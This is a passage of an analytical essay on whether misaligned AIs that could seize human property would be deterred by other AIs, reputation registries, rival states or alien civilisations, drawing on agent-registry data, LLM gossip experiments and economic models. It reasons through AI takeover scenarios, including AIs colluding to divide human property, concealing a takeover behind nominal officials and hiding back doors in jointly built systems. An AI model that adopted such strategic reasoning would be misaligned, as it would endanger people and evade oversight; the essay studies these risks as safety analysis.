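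Shared blame could weaken or strengthen deterrence for the AI in the running case. If it seizes human property and observers then distrust all AIs, the defector suffers only part of the harm, and AIs with quite different goals suffer the rest. An AI that expected observers to distrust it whatever it did would have no reputation to protect. But if observers distrust only the defector's copies and successors, nearly all the harm falls on systems that share its goals. The AI would then have reason to prevent its copies from defecting, since a betrayal by one would harm them all.

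Groups can also police their own members. Tirole points out that a car buyer does not know who built the car, but the manufacturer does and can fire a careless worker to protect its brand. Similarly, an AI developer can withdraw a model that cheats customers. After a takeover, the developer could no longer do this, and other AIs that wanted to show they were different from the cheater would have to do the policing.

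### Registries of AI agents in 2026

Developers are already building public records for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks and make payments for their users. The best-documented attempt is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard published in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It proposes an identity registry that gives each agent a lasting identifier, a reputation registry for client feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. Older schemes, such as the World Wide Web Consortium's decentralised identifiers, establish identity but keep no record of conduct.

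ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. In October, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and piece of feedback up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
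|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Items of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

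Most of the registered agents are placeholders, and most of the reviewers appear to be *Sybils*, false identities that one operator controls. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination but does not prove it, since unrelated people could have used the same currency exchange. But the largest groups of these reviewers also gave nearly identical ratings to long lists of agents, which ordinary customers would be unlikely to do.

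The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. A single rating can also completely change an agent's average, because the contract accepts values far outside any normal scale. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced it to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more perfect score would lift the typical agent above 90. The cost of adding a rating ranged from about a quarter of a cent on Base to under six cents on Ethereum. The typical agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, but that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

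The standard relies on other services to filter reviewers and calculate scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that adequate services did not yet exist. They recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, using medians instead of averages, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and making it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on that score. The last proposal resembles Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and a very rich manipulator could still afford it.

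The registries also have trouble establishing identity. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could run a different system under a record that someone else had earned. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one critic objected that it registers "service endpoints", the addresses at which software answers requests, rather than agents. An operator could replace the model behind such an address overnight. A forum proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains to one main account and keep any penalties there even after the agent broke a link. This would stop an agent from escaping a penalty by moving to another blockchain, but only if the agent could not open a new main account.

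Independent validation would help, but the validation registry was not in use on any of the three blockchains by mid-May. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also contains no case of a reviewer withdrawing feedback. *AgentValve* warns that software which decides whether to pay directly from a reputation score can put any amount of money at risk, because the score does not limit how much the buyer could lose.

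A registry this easy to manipulate might not deter a powerful AI, which might use it to disguise a successor. But the registries are less than a year old, and most of their faults have known fixes, so their record is weak evidence about what advanced AIs could build if they had strong reasons to keep track of one another.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have also tested whether language models cooperate more when they can learn about one another's conduct. An early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), used a donor game with 12 agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give to a recipient, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, and the agents did not know the number of rounds. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new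 agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each of three models.

Donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent that received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. On average, cooperation increased over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how much the first generation gave at the start. The agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the two runs that failed, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the three that succeeded. This fits the theory, in which the same players can settle into either cooperation or general defection.

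Vallinder and Hughes tested how much reputation matters by shortening the record that donors could see. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared. In another version, agents could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of another agent's. Claude agents ended up richer when they had this option. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer, so a willingness to punish does not guarantee cooperation.

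*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) introduces RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents rate themselves and each other and update the ratings after every encounter. The paper reports that RepuNet prevented cooperation from collapsing.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of agents with and without reputations. It used a donor game in which one agent could give up a fixed amount to help another or refuse, and again no pair met twice. In one condition, only those two agents learned what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also published a message about the donor that every agent could read. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

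| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

These are large effects, although the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied considerably between runs. The instructions probably contributed, because they told the agents to care only about their own long-term payoff. When gossip was allowed, they also said that the recipient's message would be permanent and might affect how others treated the donor. The agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely, though, judging by the scores, each run stopped after eight rounds, in which every agent was a donor four times. The experiment shows that these models can recognise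 and respond to an incentive to protect their reputations, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice the incentive without a reminder.

Gossip works here for the same reason reputation works in the earlier models. If agents take turns giving and receiving, and nobody helps a known defector, helping is at least as good as refusing when δ ≥ *c*/*b*, where *c* and *b* are again the cost and benefit of help. The models in the experiments also generally helped more when the researchers told them to give future payoffs more weight.

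This condition assumes that recipients tell the truth. In the strategy that Zhu and colleagues analyse, lying neither helps nor hurts a recipient, because others judge it only by its conduct as a donor. Even a small bribe could therefore make a false report worthwhile, and an AI that had seized the world's factories could offer very large ones.

Lying usually failed in the experiments. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the liars. This was a mild test compared with the coordinated reviewers on Base, because there were only two liars and they had nothing to offer their accomplices.

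Reputation also depends on how far news travels. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Arlei Silva (2026) trained simpler agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agents played a group prisoner's dilemma and a game in which they harvested apples that stopped growing back if they took too many. Each agent either kept its opinions of others private, shared them with its neighbours or shared them with everyone. How widely the agents shared their opinions affected cooperation in both games, and in the harvesting game sharing led to larger harvests and fewer attacks. However, the researchers made each agent's reputation part of its reward, whereas a misaligned AI might care about its reputation only as a means to something else.

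No agent can win outright in these games, so one that cheats still needs the others in the next round, as in the theoretical models. The victims are also the same kind of agent as the observers, so the experiments do not test whether AIs would penalise another AI for robbing humans.

In the version of the game closest to the running case, Zhu and colleagues told the agents exactly how many rounds there would be. Some of the chat models kept cooperating, but the models trained to reason at length mostly defected, even when gossip could expose them. If more capable AIs respond to incentives the same way, gossip will restrain them only while they expect to need the other players.

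## AI systems in other companies and countries as observers

Unlike the models in the gossip experiments, an AI that coexists with other advanced systems might never reach a last round of interaction, because it would keep needing their chips, energy and skills. Those systems could also punish it unintentionally. If its seizure of human property made them fear losing their own, they would work and invest less, and the AI would have less to buy.

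### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* bases an argument for human safety on this fear. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose. His main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't, partly because they like Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the larger reason is that nobody elsewhere would feel safe afterwards, since a country that had robbed one state could rob another.

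Applied to a group of AIs strong enough to dispossess humans, the argument has four steps.

1. Each AI owns property and trades with others that do.
2. If the group takes what humans own, every AI learns that ownership no longer protects the weak, and few can be sure of always being strong.
3. Owners who expect to lose what they have work and invest less, so production falls.
4. Each member of the group loses more in security and trade than it gains from its share of the loot.

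The AIs need not like humans or have any use for their labour. Even if humans lived entirely off rents and dividends, robbing them would still unsettle other owners.

Assadi's evidence for the third step is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. He says in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war straight after a world war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. In addition, the Bolsheviks took property from people who were producing things. If humans produced nothing, taking their property would not directly disrupt production, and any harm would have to come from alarm among other owners.

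Filan pressed this point on AXRP, suggesting that AIs could agree to let only useful owners keep their property. Useful AIs would then have no cause for alarm. Assadi replied that an AI's usefulness may not last. The weakest AIs can expect better models to replace them. They will then be idle owners, as the humans are now, so a rule that lets others take idle owners' property threatens them too. Assadi's argument works only if AI keeps improving and older systems have savings and interests of their own. A system that expected its successors to pursue the same goals would have less reason to worry about becoming obsolete.

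Some AIs might be too advanced to expect to be replaced. Filan imagined an economy in which such AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to a takeover with something like a general strike. Filan objected that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could leave little worth capturing. Both treated the security of future data centres as an open question.

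The more property humans own, the greater the risk of later losing everything must be to deter AIs from seizing it. Suppose all property is worth 100 units, of which humans own 80 and ten equal AIs own 2 each. If the AIs divide up the humans' property, each holds 10. Even with a 75 percent chance of then losing everything, an AI could expect to keep 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 it started with. But if humans owned only 10 units and each AI already had 9, the seizure would raise an AI's holding from 9 to 10, and any risk of total loss above 10 percent would leave it worse off on average. If the seizure also reduced production, deterrence would be stronger in both cases. Still, AIs' fear of being the next target protects humans best when humans own a small share of all property, and in the running case they own most of it.

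One theft might also lead to others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating someone. If a hundred such AIs acted independently, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one would expropriate someone, and the rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning", though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

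### A rule that leaves humans out

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to another system of ownership. He considers three alternatives: property rights for a single dominant AI, for AIs that coordinate far better than humans, or for all AIs and nobody else.

If a single AI dominated, there would be no owners of other AI systems for it to alarm. This could happen if AI software began improving itself so quickly that one system outgrew the rest. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of such a runaway at 5 to 10 percent. His estimate starts from how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above one, progress speeds up by itself. He thinks the odds that it is above one for AI are roughly even, then lowers them because the supply of chips would be fixed during a runaway and the AIs would have to generate their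 own data. He calls the underlying measurements extremely noisy, so the final figure is mostly judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to arguments of this kind in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They think it is hard to say whether one AI will dominate, and that several AIs might merge or build a joint successor to represent all their goals. But they expect humans to lose out even if many AIs survive and respect one another's property. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn would not think him a thief. Humans never recognised the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored that of people from other cultures. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking whatever they wanted from humans.

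They compare human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. Nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end, but they would expect the city's humans to eventually hold nearly all the power.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that AIs may not have to judge one another by past conduct. This depends on legibility, or how well an outsider can tell from an agent's workings what it will do. If an AI could inspect its neighbour's mind and confirm that the neighbour would respect AI property, it would not need to worry about how the neighbour had treated humans. Humans could not take part in such checks, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

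Reciprocity could grow among AIs while increasingly excluding humans. AIs that could read one another's records and do one another large favours would easily meet Nowak and Sigmund's condition for helping strangers. This would not help humans if the records left out how AIs treated humans.

Assadi doubts that AIs will become so legible. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it. He also denies that a large gap in sophistication leads the more sophisticated party to steal from the other. His example is that Amazon understands contracts and logistics far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his stock. The example is weaker than it looks, because both answer to the same courts and police, which Amazon cannot overpower.

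Filan said on AXRP that if people feared setting a precedent for how AIs might treat them, they would have a reason to stop killing pigs, but few have stopped. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AIs, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Those are real differences, but human behaviour so far supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

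On a rule that protects only AIs, Assadi asks why the world should divide between AIs and humans when it could divide into rival alliances that each include both. He thinks that denying AIs all rights would make a division between AIs and humans more likely, just as slavery led some rebels to attack free people indiscriminately. In his reading of history, conquerors seldom took everything. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. The settlers there found no authority to negotiate with and had never shared a system of property with the inhabitants. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful society of AIs confronted them suddenly, and safer if AIs joined the human economy gradually.

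Gradual entry would give AIs a stake in existing law, but it might not stop them from changing the law later. Assadi's point about obsolescence is a strong objection to a rule that protects only useful AIs, since any AI might one day stop being useful, but a much weaker objection to a rule that protects every AI, including obsolete ones. Under the second rule, the weakest AIs would have to judge whether systems that had discarded one set of owners would keep their word to another.

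### Alliances among misaligned AIs

Some people hope to set misaligned AIs against one another. If the AIs have different goals, they have no more loyalty to each other than to humans, so humans could have them supervise one another and reward any that reported a plot.

The usual objection is that the AIs would share an interest in dividing up what humans own, and could negotiate with each other far more easily than with humans. Similarly, suppose two hostile industrial powers arrived in the territory of a small farming people, whose leader offered to help each against the other. The powers would know each other's history and methods, and could settle in minutes what the leader would need weeks to understand. They might agree to divide the land because they would lose less that way than by fighting over it.

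European colonial powers fought each other repeatedly for territory, and in North America both Britain and France relied on native allies. The fate of a native people depended partly on which side it chose. By analogy, AIs whose goals partly matched human goals might join humans against AIs whose goals did not. But rivalry among the colonisers seldom left the colonised better off in the end. It gave them bargaining power while they had something one side needed, such as fighters or local knowledge, and humans might have little of that kind to offer a superintelligence.

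AIs that conspired against humans would also need to divide what they gained. Assadi uses bargaining theory to give two reasons why even rational parties fail to agree: they cannot safely reveal how strong they are, and they cannot bind their future selves. The AIs could solve both problems by building a joint successor to pursue a weighted mix of their goals, if they could trust its design. Once an AI had taken its share, it would be an accomplice, so fear of its disapproval would not deter any other AI.

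### Two models of trade with a stronger AI

An AI might also spare humans because it values what they produce, even if no one else was watching. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

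Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A court can then enforce small bargains, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. In their example, each exchange earns each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only if the players are very patient. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9994. An AI that traded every day would have to value a benefit a year away at no less than about 80 percent of the same benefit now. One that traded once a year could discount future benefits by no more than about 0.06 percent a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the smaller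 each exchange is compared with the prize for attacking, the more patient the AI must be for peace to hold.

Trade also depends on trust. Each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. If lasting trade were worth 6,000 points to each side, trading would be worth the risk only if the other side was more than 50 percent likely to trade. If trade were worth 5,100 points, that probability would have to be more than 91 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights early would help by signaling that humans meant to cooperate.

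They concede that their scheme fails if humans have nothing left to sell, but they think human labour could remain valuable long after AIs can do every job better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, human workers would use up what it most needed, and it would have reason to take over power production and let them starve. The proposal is also meant for AIs that would find a war with humans risky or damaging, so it does not cover the AI in the running case.

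*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) does consider an AI that strong. The AI cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. The paper starts with a weaker AI and makes the humans' position worse in stages.

- **A government can punish the AI.** The AI trades if punishing a theft would cost humans less than tolerating it.
- **Humans can move to a rival AI's territory.** The local AI takes only some of the zinc, so that they stay.
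- **Humans cannot leave.** The AI taxes them, because people who lose everything stop producing.
- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** Humans produce just enough to live on, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance.

The same condition governs the cases of flight and taxation. Let *S* be what the AI gets at once by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in every period if it takes only part. It holds back when

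δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, δ must be at least 0.5. If robots could run the mines almost as well as people, raising *s* to 5, δ would have to be at least 0.8. If *s* reached 6, no amount of patience would be enough. Thompson assumes throughout that *s* is smaller than *T*, so his result depends on humans producing something the AI cannot easily replace. He expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

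Patience would keep people alive and working but would not protect their property. An AI that taxes people and gives them nothing in return has still broken any agreement to trade, and Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery. Payment in advance is better for humans, but it protects only goods they have not yet made, so the AI could still take the mine, the land and the power station.

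The table compares these sources of restraint with the fear of being next.

| Source of restraint | Whose response matters | Must humans still produce something useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being next | Other AIs that learn of the seizure | No |
| Repeated contracts | Humans, backed by courts | Yes |
| Punishment | A human government | No |
| Flight | Humans, who move to a rival AI | Yes |
| Taxation | Humans, who produce less if they lose everything | Yes |
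| Payment in advance | Humans, who withhold future output | Yes |

Only the fear of being next requires an outside observer. Flight requires a rival AI that takes less than the local AI does, but the rival doesn't need to know or care what the local AI has done.

### Observers in rival states

Alaskans and other Americans live under one constitution, but rival countries have no common authority above them. Assadi observes that when a gap in sophistication did make expropriation rational, the groups were often military opponents with no shared legal system. If an AI took over one country and dispossessed its citizens, an AI in another might trust its own army to protect its property and see no precedent in the seizure. It would have more reason for alarm if it, or the people it served, owned assets in the first country, like a foreign lender facing a default.

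Secrecy would make the seizure harder to detect. States have military reasons to hide their most capable systems, and an AI that controlled a government could leave the ministers in office. Outsiders might mistake a change in factory ownership for ordinary nationalisation. The less likely discovery is, the more trade the AI must stand to lose for the threat to deter it. Salib and Goldstein point out that two sides are more likely to fight when they cannot judge each other's strength, so a hidden AI might also provoke a war unrelated to its treatment of humans.

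Rival states also have reasons to accuse each other falsely. Suppose other countries think there is a 10 percent chance that a certain AI has robbed its citizens. A rival state always reports a real robbery, and it invents one 5 percent of the time when none has happened. Its accusation should then raise the others' estimate to 69 percent. If it invented one half the time, the estimate should rise only to 18 percent. False accusations also weaken the incentive to behave well, because a penalty deters only to the extent that it falls more heavily on the guilty than on the innocent. Agent registries would not solve this if each state kept its own and distrusted the others'.

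The rival might also prefer to profit from the seizure, by buying the stolen minerals cheaply or recognising the new regime in return for technology. Salib and Goldstein give an example about humans and AIs that applies equally well to two states. If the sides fight over a pool of resources, they destroy 20 percent of it, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 percent from a war and should prefer any settlement that gives it more. If an AI that had seized a country offered its rival 45 percent of whatever they both claimed, the rival would expect to get less by going to war to punish it.

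The rival would have to believe that the AI would honour the settlement as it grew stronger. Otherwise the rival might attack while it still had the advantage, which is how some historians explain the outbreak of the First World War. Fear of such an attack could deter a sudden takeover, because seizing a whole economy would make an AI more powerful very quickly. But an AI that gained the same power honestly would face the same danger, so the threat would discourage rapid growth more than it would discourage betrayal.

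A rival state's AI might, however, faithfully serve that state's people. Because it would be protecting human property, it would be less likely than a misaligned AI to see humans as Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer sees his hens. It could reasonably treat a seizure across the border as a warning about what the other AI might do to the people it served. But it would be loyal to its own citizens, so it would have reason to accept 45 percent if that was the best it could get for them.

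## Alien civilisations as later observers

An AI that had bought off or absorbed every rival on Earth would still not know who else was in the universe. If it spread to other stars, it might eventually meet an equally powerful civilisation, or an AI that one had built. Several writers think this prospect gives it a reason to treat humans well now, because by the time of the meeting it could no longer change how it had treated them.

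### Proposals for an alien audience

The fullest version of this idea is an essay arguing that a superintelligence might preserve the species that made it. The AI would not know whether other civilisations exist, where they are or how they reason. Killing humanity is irreversible, whereas keeping people alive leaves the AI free to decide later. Living humans would also show another civilisation that the AI could restrain itself towards someone weaker, which might matter a great deal if that civilisation were represented by an alien AI loyal to its own makers. The essay presents sparing people as a precaution that would require little of the AI.

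Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds. The essay responds that two AIs meeting for the first time would not know which was more advanced. An AI that allowed inspection would expose its weaknesses, and a cleverer stranger could display a trustworthy design while hiding its real one. An AI whose creators are still alive can offer their survival as evidence that it is trustworthy, without letting the other AI inspect it.

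The policy is vague about what humans would get, since preservation could mean anything from a thriving, independent humanity to bare subsistence. The author also concedes that the AI might see humans as a danger because they could build a second AI or side with the aliens at first contact.

Adam Ford's essay *Cosmic Auditability* emphasises records rather than survivors. Ford expects mature civilisations to read an AI's history. If they can, an AI could not satisfy them just by presenting some contented humans, and theft might count against it as well as killing.

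*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humans announce a rule in advance. Their broadcast would also include a threat against misaligned AIs, what humans know about aligning AI, and an offer to cooperate. Under this rule, a future AI that shared human values would share the universe with another AI only if that AI was aligned with its own makers and they had adopted the same rule. It would check both conditions by reading the other AI's source code. It would fight aligned AIs whose makers had heard the rule and ignored it, because they would benefit from the rule's protection without contributing to it. A misaligned AI from Earth might change its own goals to become partly aligned with humans and so avoid a war with followers of the rule.

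A separate plan requires less of everyone. Humans would warn aliens not to run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth until they had verified who was in charge there. They would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise to do the same for AIs that aliens build. The warning would make it harder for a misaligned AI to spread by transmitting copies of itself, so it would gain less from a takeover. The suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, so an AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there had listened.

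| Proposal | What aliens would examine | What an AI must do to be treated well |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving progenitors | The surviving creators | Keep them alive, preferably in good conditions |
| *Cosmic Auditability* | The AI's history | Have a good record |
| *Mitigating the damage* | The AI's source code | Share its makers' values, and have makers who adopted the rule |
| Andromeda warning | How the AI treated its makers | Treat them well |

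Under the rule in *Mitigating the damage*, an AI that left human property alone while pursuing its own goals would still be an enemy. The other proposals offer the AI in the running case something for keeping its agreement, provided that aliens care whether it does. Whether aliens might share the kind of norms Bostrom imagines is a separate question.

### How strong the other AI would be

An AI's fear of a future enemy should depend on how powerful that enemy will be when they meet. *Mitigating the damage* assumes that every AI expands in all directions at close to the speed of light. The radius of its territory is then proportional to its age, and the volume to the cube of the radius. An AI twice as old as the one it meets therefore holds 2³ = 8 times as much. The author also assumes, with some hesitation, that each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. If one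 AI's age is *t* and the other's is *u*, the first loses with probability

*u*³/(*t*³ + *u*³).

| Age compared with the other AI | Resources compared with the other AI | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Half as old | 1/8 | 89% |
| Equally old | 1 | 50% |
| Twice as old | 8 | 11% |
| Three times as old | 27 | 4% |
| Ten times as old | 1,000 | 0.1% |

If an AI would lose everything in a defeat, it should be willing to give up as much as a share of its resources equal to its chance of losing to avoid the war. An AI that expected an equally old opponent would give up at most half, while one that expected to be ten times older would give up at most a thousandth. The odds depend only on the ratio of the AIs' ages, so apart from discounting, it doesn't matter whether they meet in a million years or a billion.

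The cube rule is a rough approximation. The Milky Way is a disc only about a thousand light-years thick through most of its width, so an expanding AI would soon run out of new stars above and below. Its territory would then grow with the square of its age, and would hardly grow at all while it crossed the gap to the next galaxy. The cube rule becomes reasonable again for territories that contain many galaxies, but at the largest scales the expansion of space slows the growth and eventually stops it.

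The assumption about war is shakier. An AI whose territory extended a billion light-years in every direction would need at least a billion years to move anything from the centre to the border. In a shorter war, it could not use most of its eightfold advantage over an AI half its age, and the two might fight on nearly even terms. Older AIs would then have more to fear than the table implies, but they would have less to fear if small advantages tend to grow during a war. For example, if the odds depended on the square of each side's resources, the older AI would win 64 times out of 65.

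### Whether anyone is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that an empty universe should not surprise anyone. Earlier researchers had often multiplied single best guesses for quantities such as the fraction of planets that develop life. The paper illustrates the problem with an invented example, in which the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint of 0.1 gives about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with practically no chance of there being none. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few low values can bring the product close to zero.

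"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on current scientific knowledge to estimate a 52 percent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that they are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The low figures assume only that a search of a thousand stars found nothing, while the high ones also treat the absence of alien settlers as evidence. Most of the uncertainty is about how easily life begins, for which the assumed range spans dozens of orders of magnitude, so the percentages mostly reflect how little is known. They also describe only the present, and an AI could later meet civilisations that have yet to evolve.

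Some civilisations would be out of reach even if they existed. Tristan Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, puts the region that humans can still affect at about 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume. If exactly one other civilisation existed at a random place in the observable universe, an AI leaving Earth now would have about a 1 in 22 chance of being able to reach its home. If the aliens also set out now at nearly the speed of light, the two could meet from up to twice as far apart, which multiplies the volume by eight and makes the chance of being able to meet about 36 percent.

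*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of when such a meeting might happen. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there. The model assumes that life must pass several "hard steps" to produce a technological civilisation, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. With the paper's middle estimate of *n* = 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most civilisations should therefore appear far in the future, on planets around stars that outlive the Sun, which makes humans seem strangely early.

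Hanson and his co-authors explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in empty space has to do so before then. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that the present is a typical date for one to begin. Because astronomers see none, they infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, but fast ones would follow closely behind their own light, so few observers could see them coming.

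On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. One that started from Earth would probably meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years. The table shows how long a civilisation expands before it first meets another, under two combinations of assumptions. The columns are for the earliest 1, 25 and 75 percent of cases.

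| Assumptions | 1% have met by | 25% have met by | 75% have met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

An AI that believed this model would expect to meet aliens eventually, but almost certainly not within the next million years. It should also expect the first civilisation it met to be powerful. Hanson and colleagues calculate that even one quiet civilisation is likely to have existed in the Milky Way's past only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one.

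*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the model's basic assumption by proposing that there may have been no hard steps. The usual candidates include the first complex cells and the first animals, each of which seems to have evolved only once. But early Earth could not have supported either, so they may have appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed. Humans would then have arrived late in Earth's history because the planet took billions of years to become suitable for them. Mills and his co-authors do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If they are right, civilisations like ours may be more common than Hanson's team assumes, but there is much less support for the dates in the table.

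Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes no hard steps. In his model, galaxies occasionally launch self-copying probes or something similar, which spread at a constant speed and leave no room for new observers. With probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Therefore, either launches are extraordinarily rare or humans live in one of the remaining gaps. Humans could only have evolved in a gap, so their existence is little evidence either way. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that a mostly full universe with an empty region around Earth conflicts with the principle that the universe looks much the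 same everywhere on large scales. Astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

Cook's results for the Center on Long-Term Risk depend heavily on how people reason about their own place in the universe. If a theory becomes more credible the more observers like us it implies, Cook finds it almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie in the part of the future that humans could affect. If people should instead reason as if they were random members of the class of observers that actually exist, Cook finds a probability of about 85 percent that there are none. But this second result reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, because humans would then be very unusual unless something prevented most later civilisations from appearing.

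Cook presented the 85 percent figure as a failure to replicate the original finding. In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson praises the analysis as careful but defends the original argument against an appendix that calls part of it "problematic". The dispute depends on a philosophical question that more astronomical data might not resolve, so an AI could reasonably remain uncertain too.

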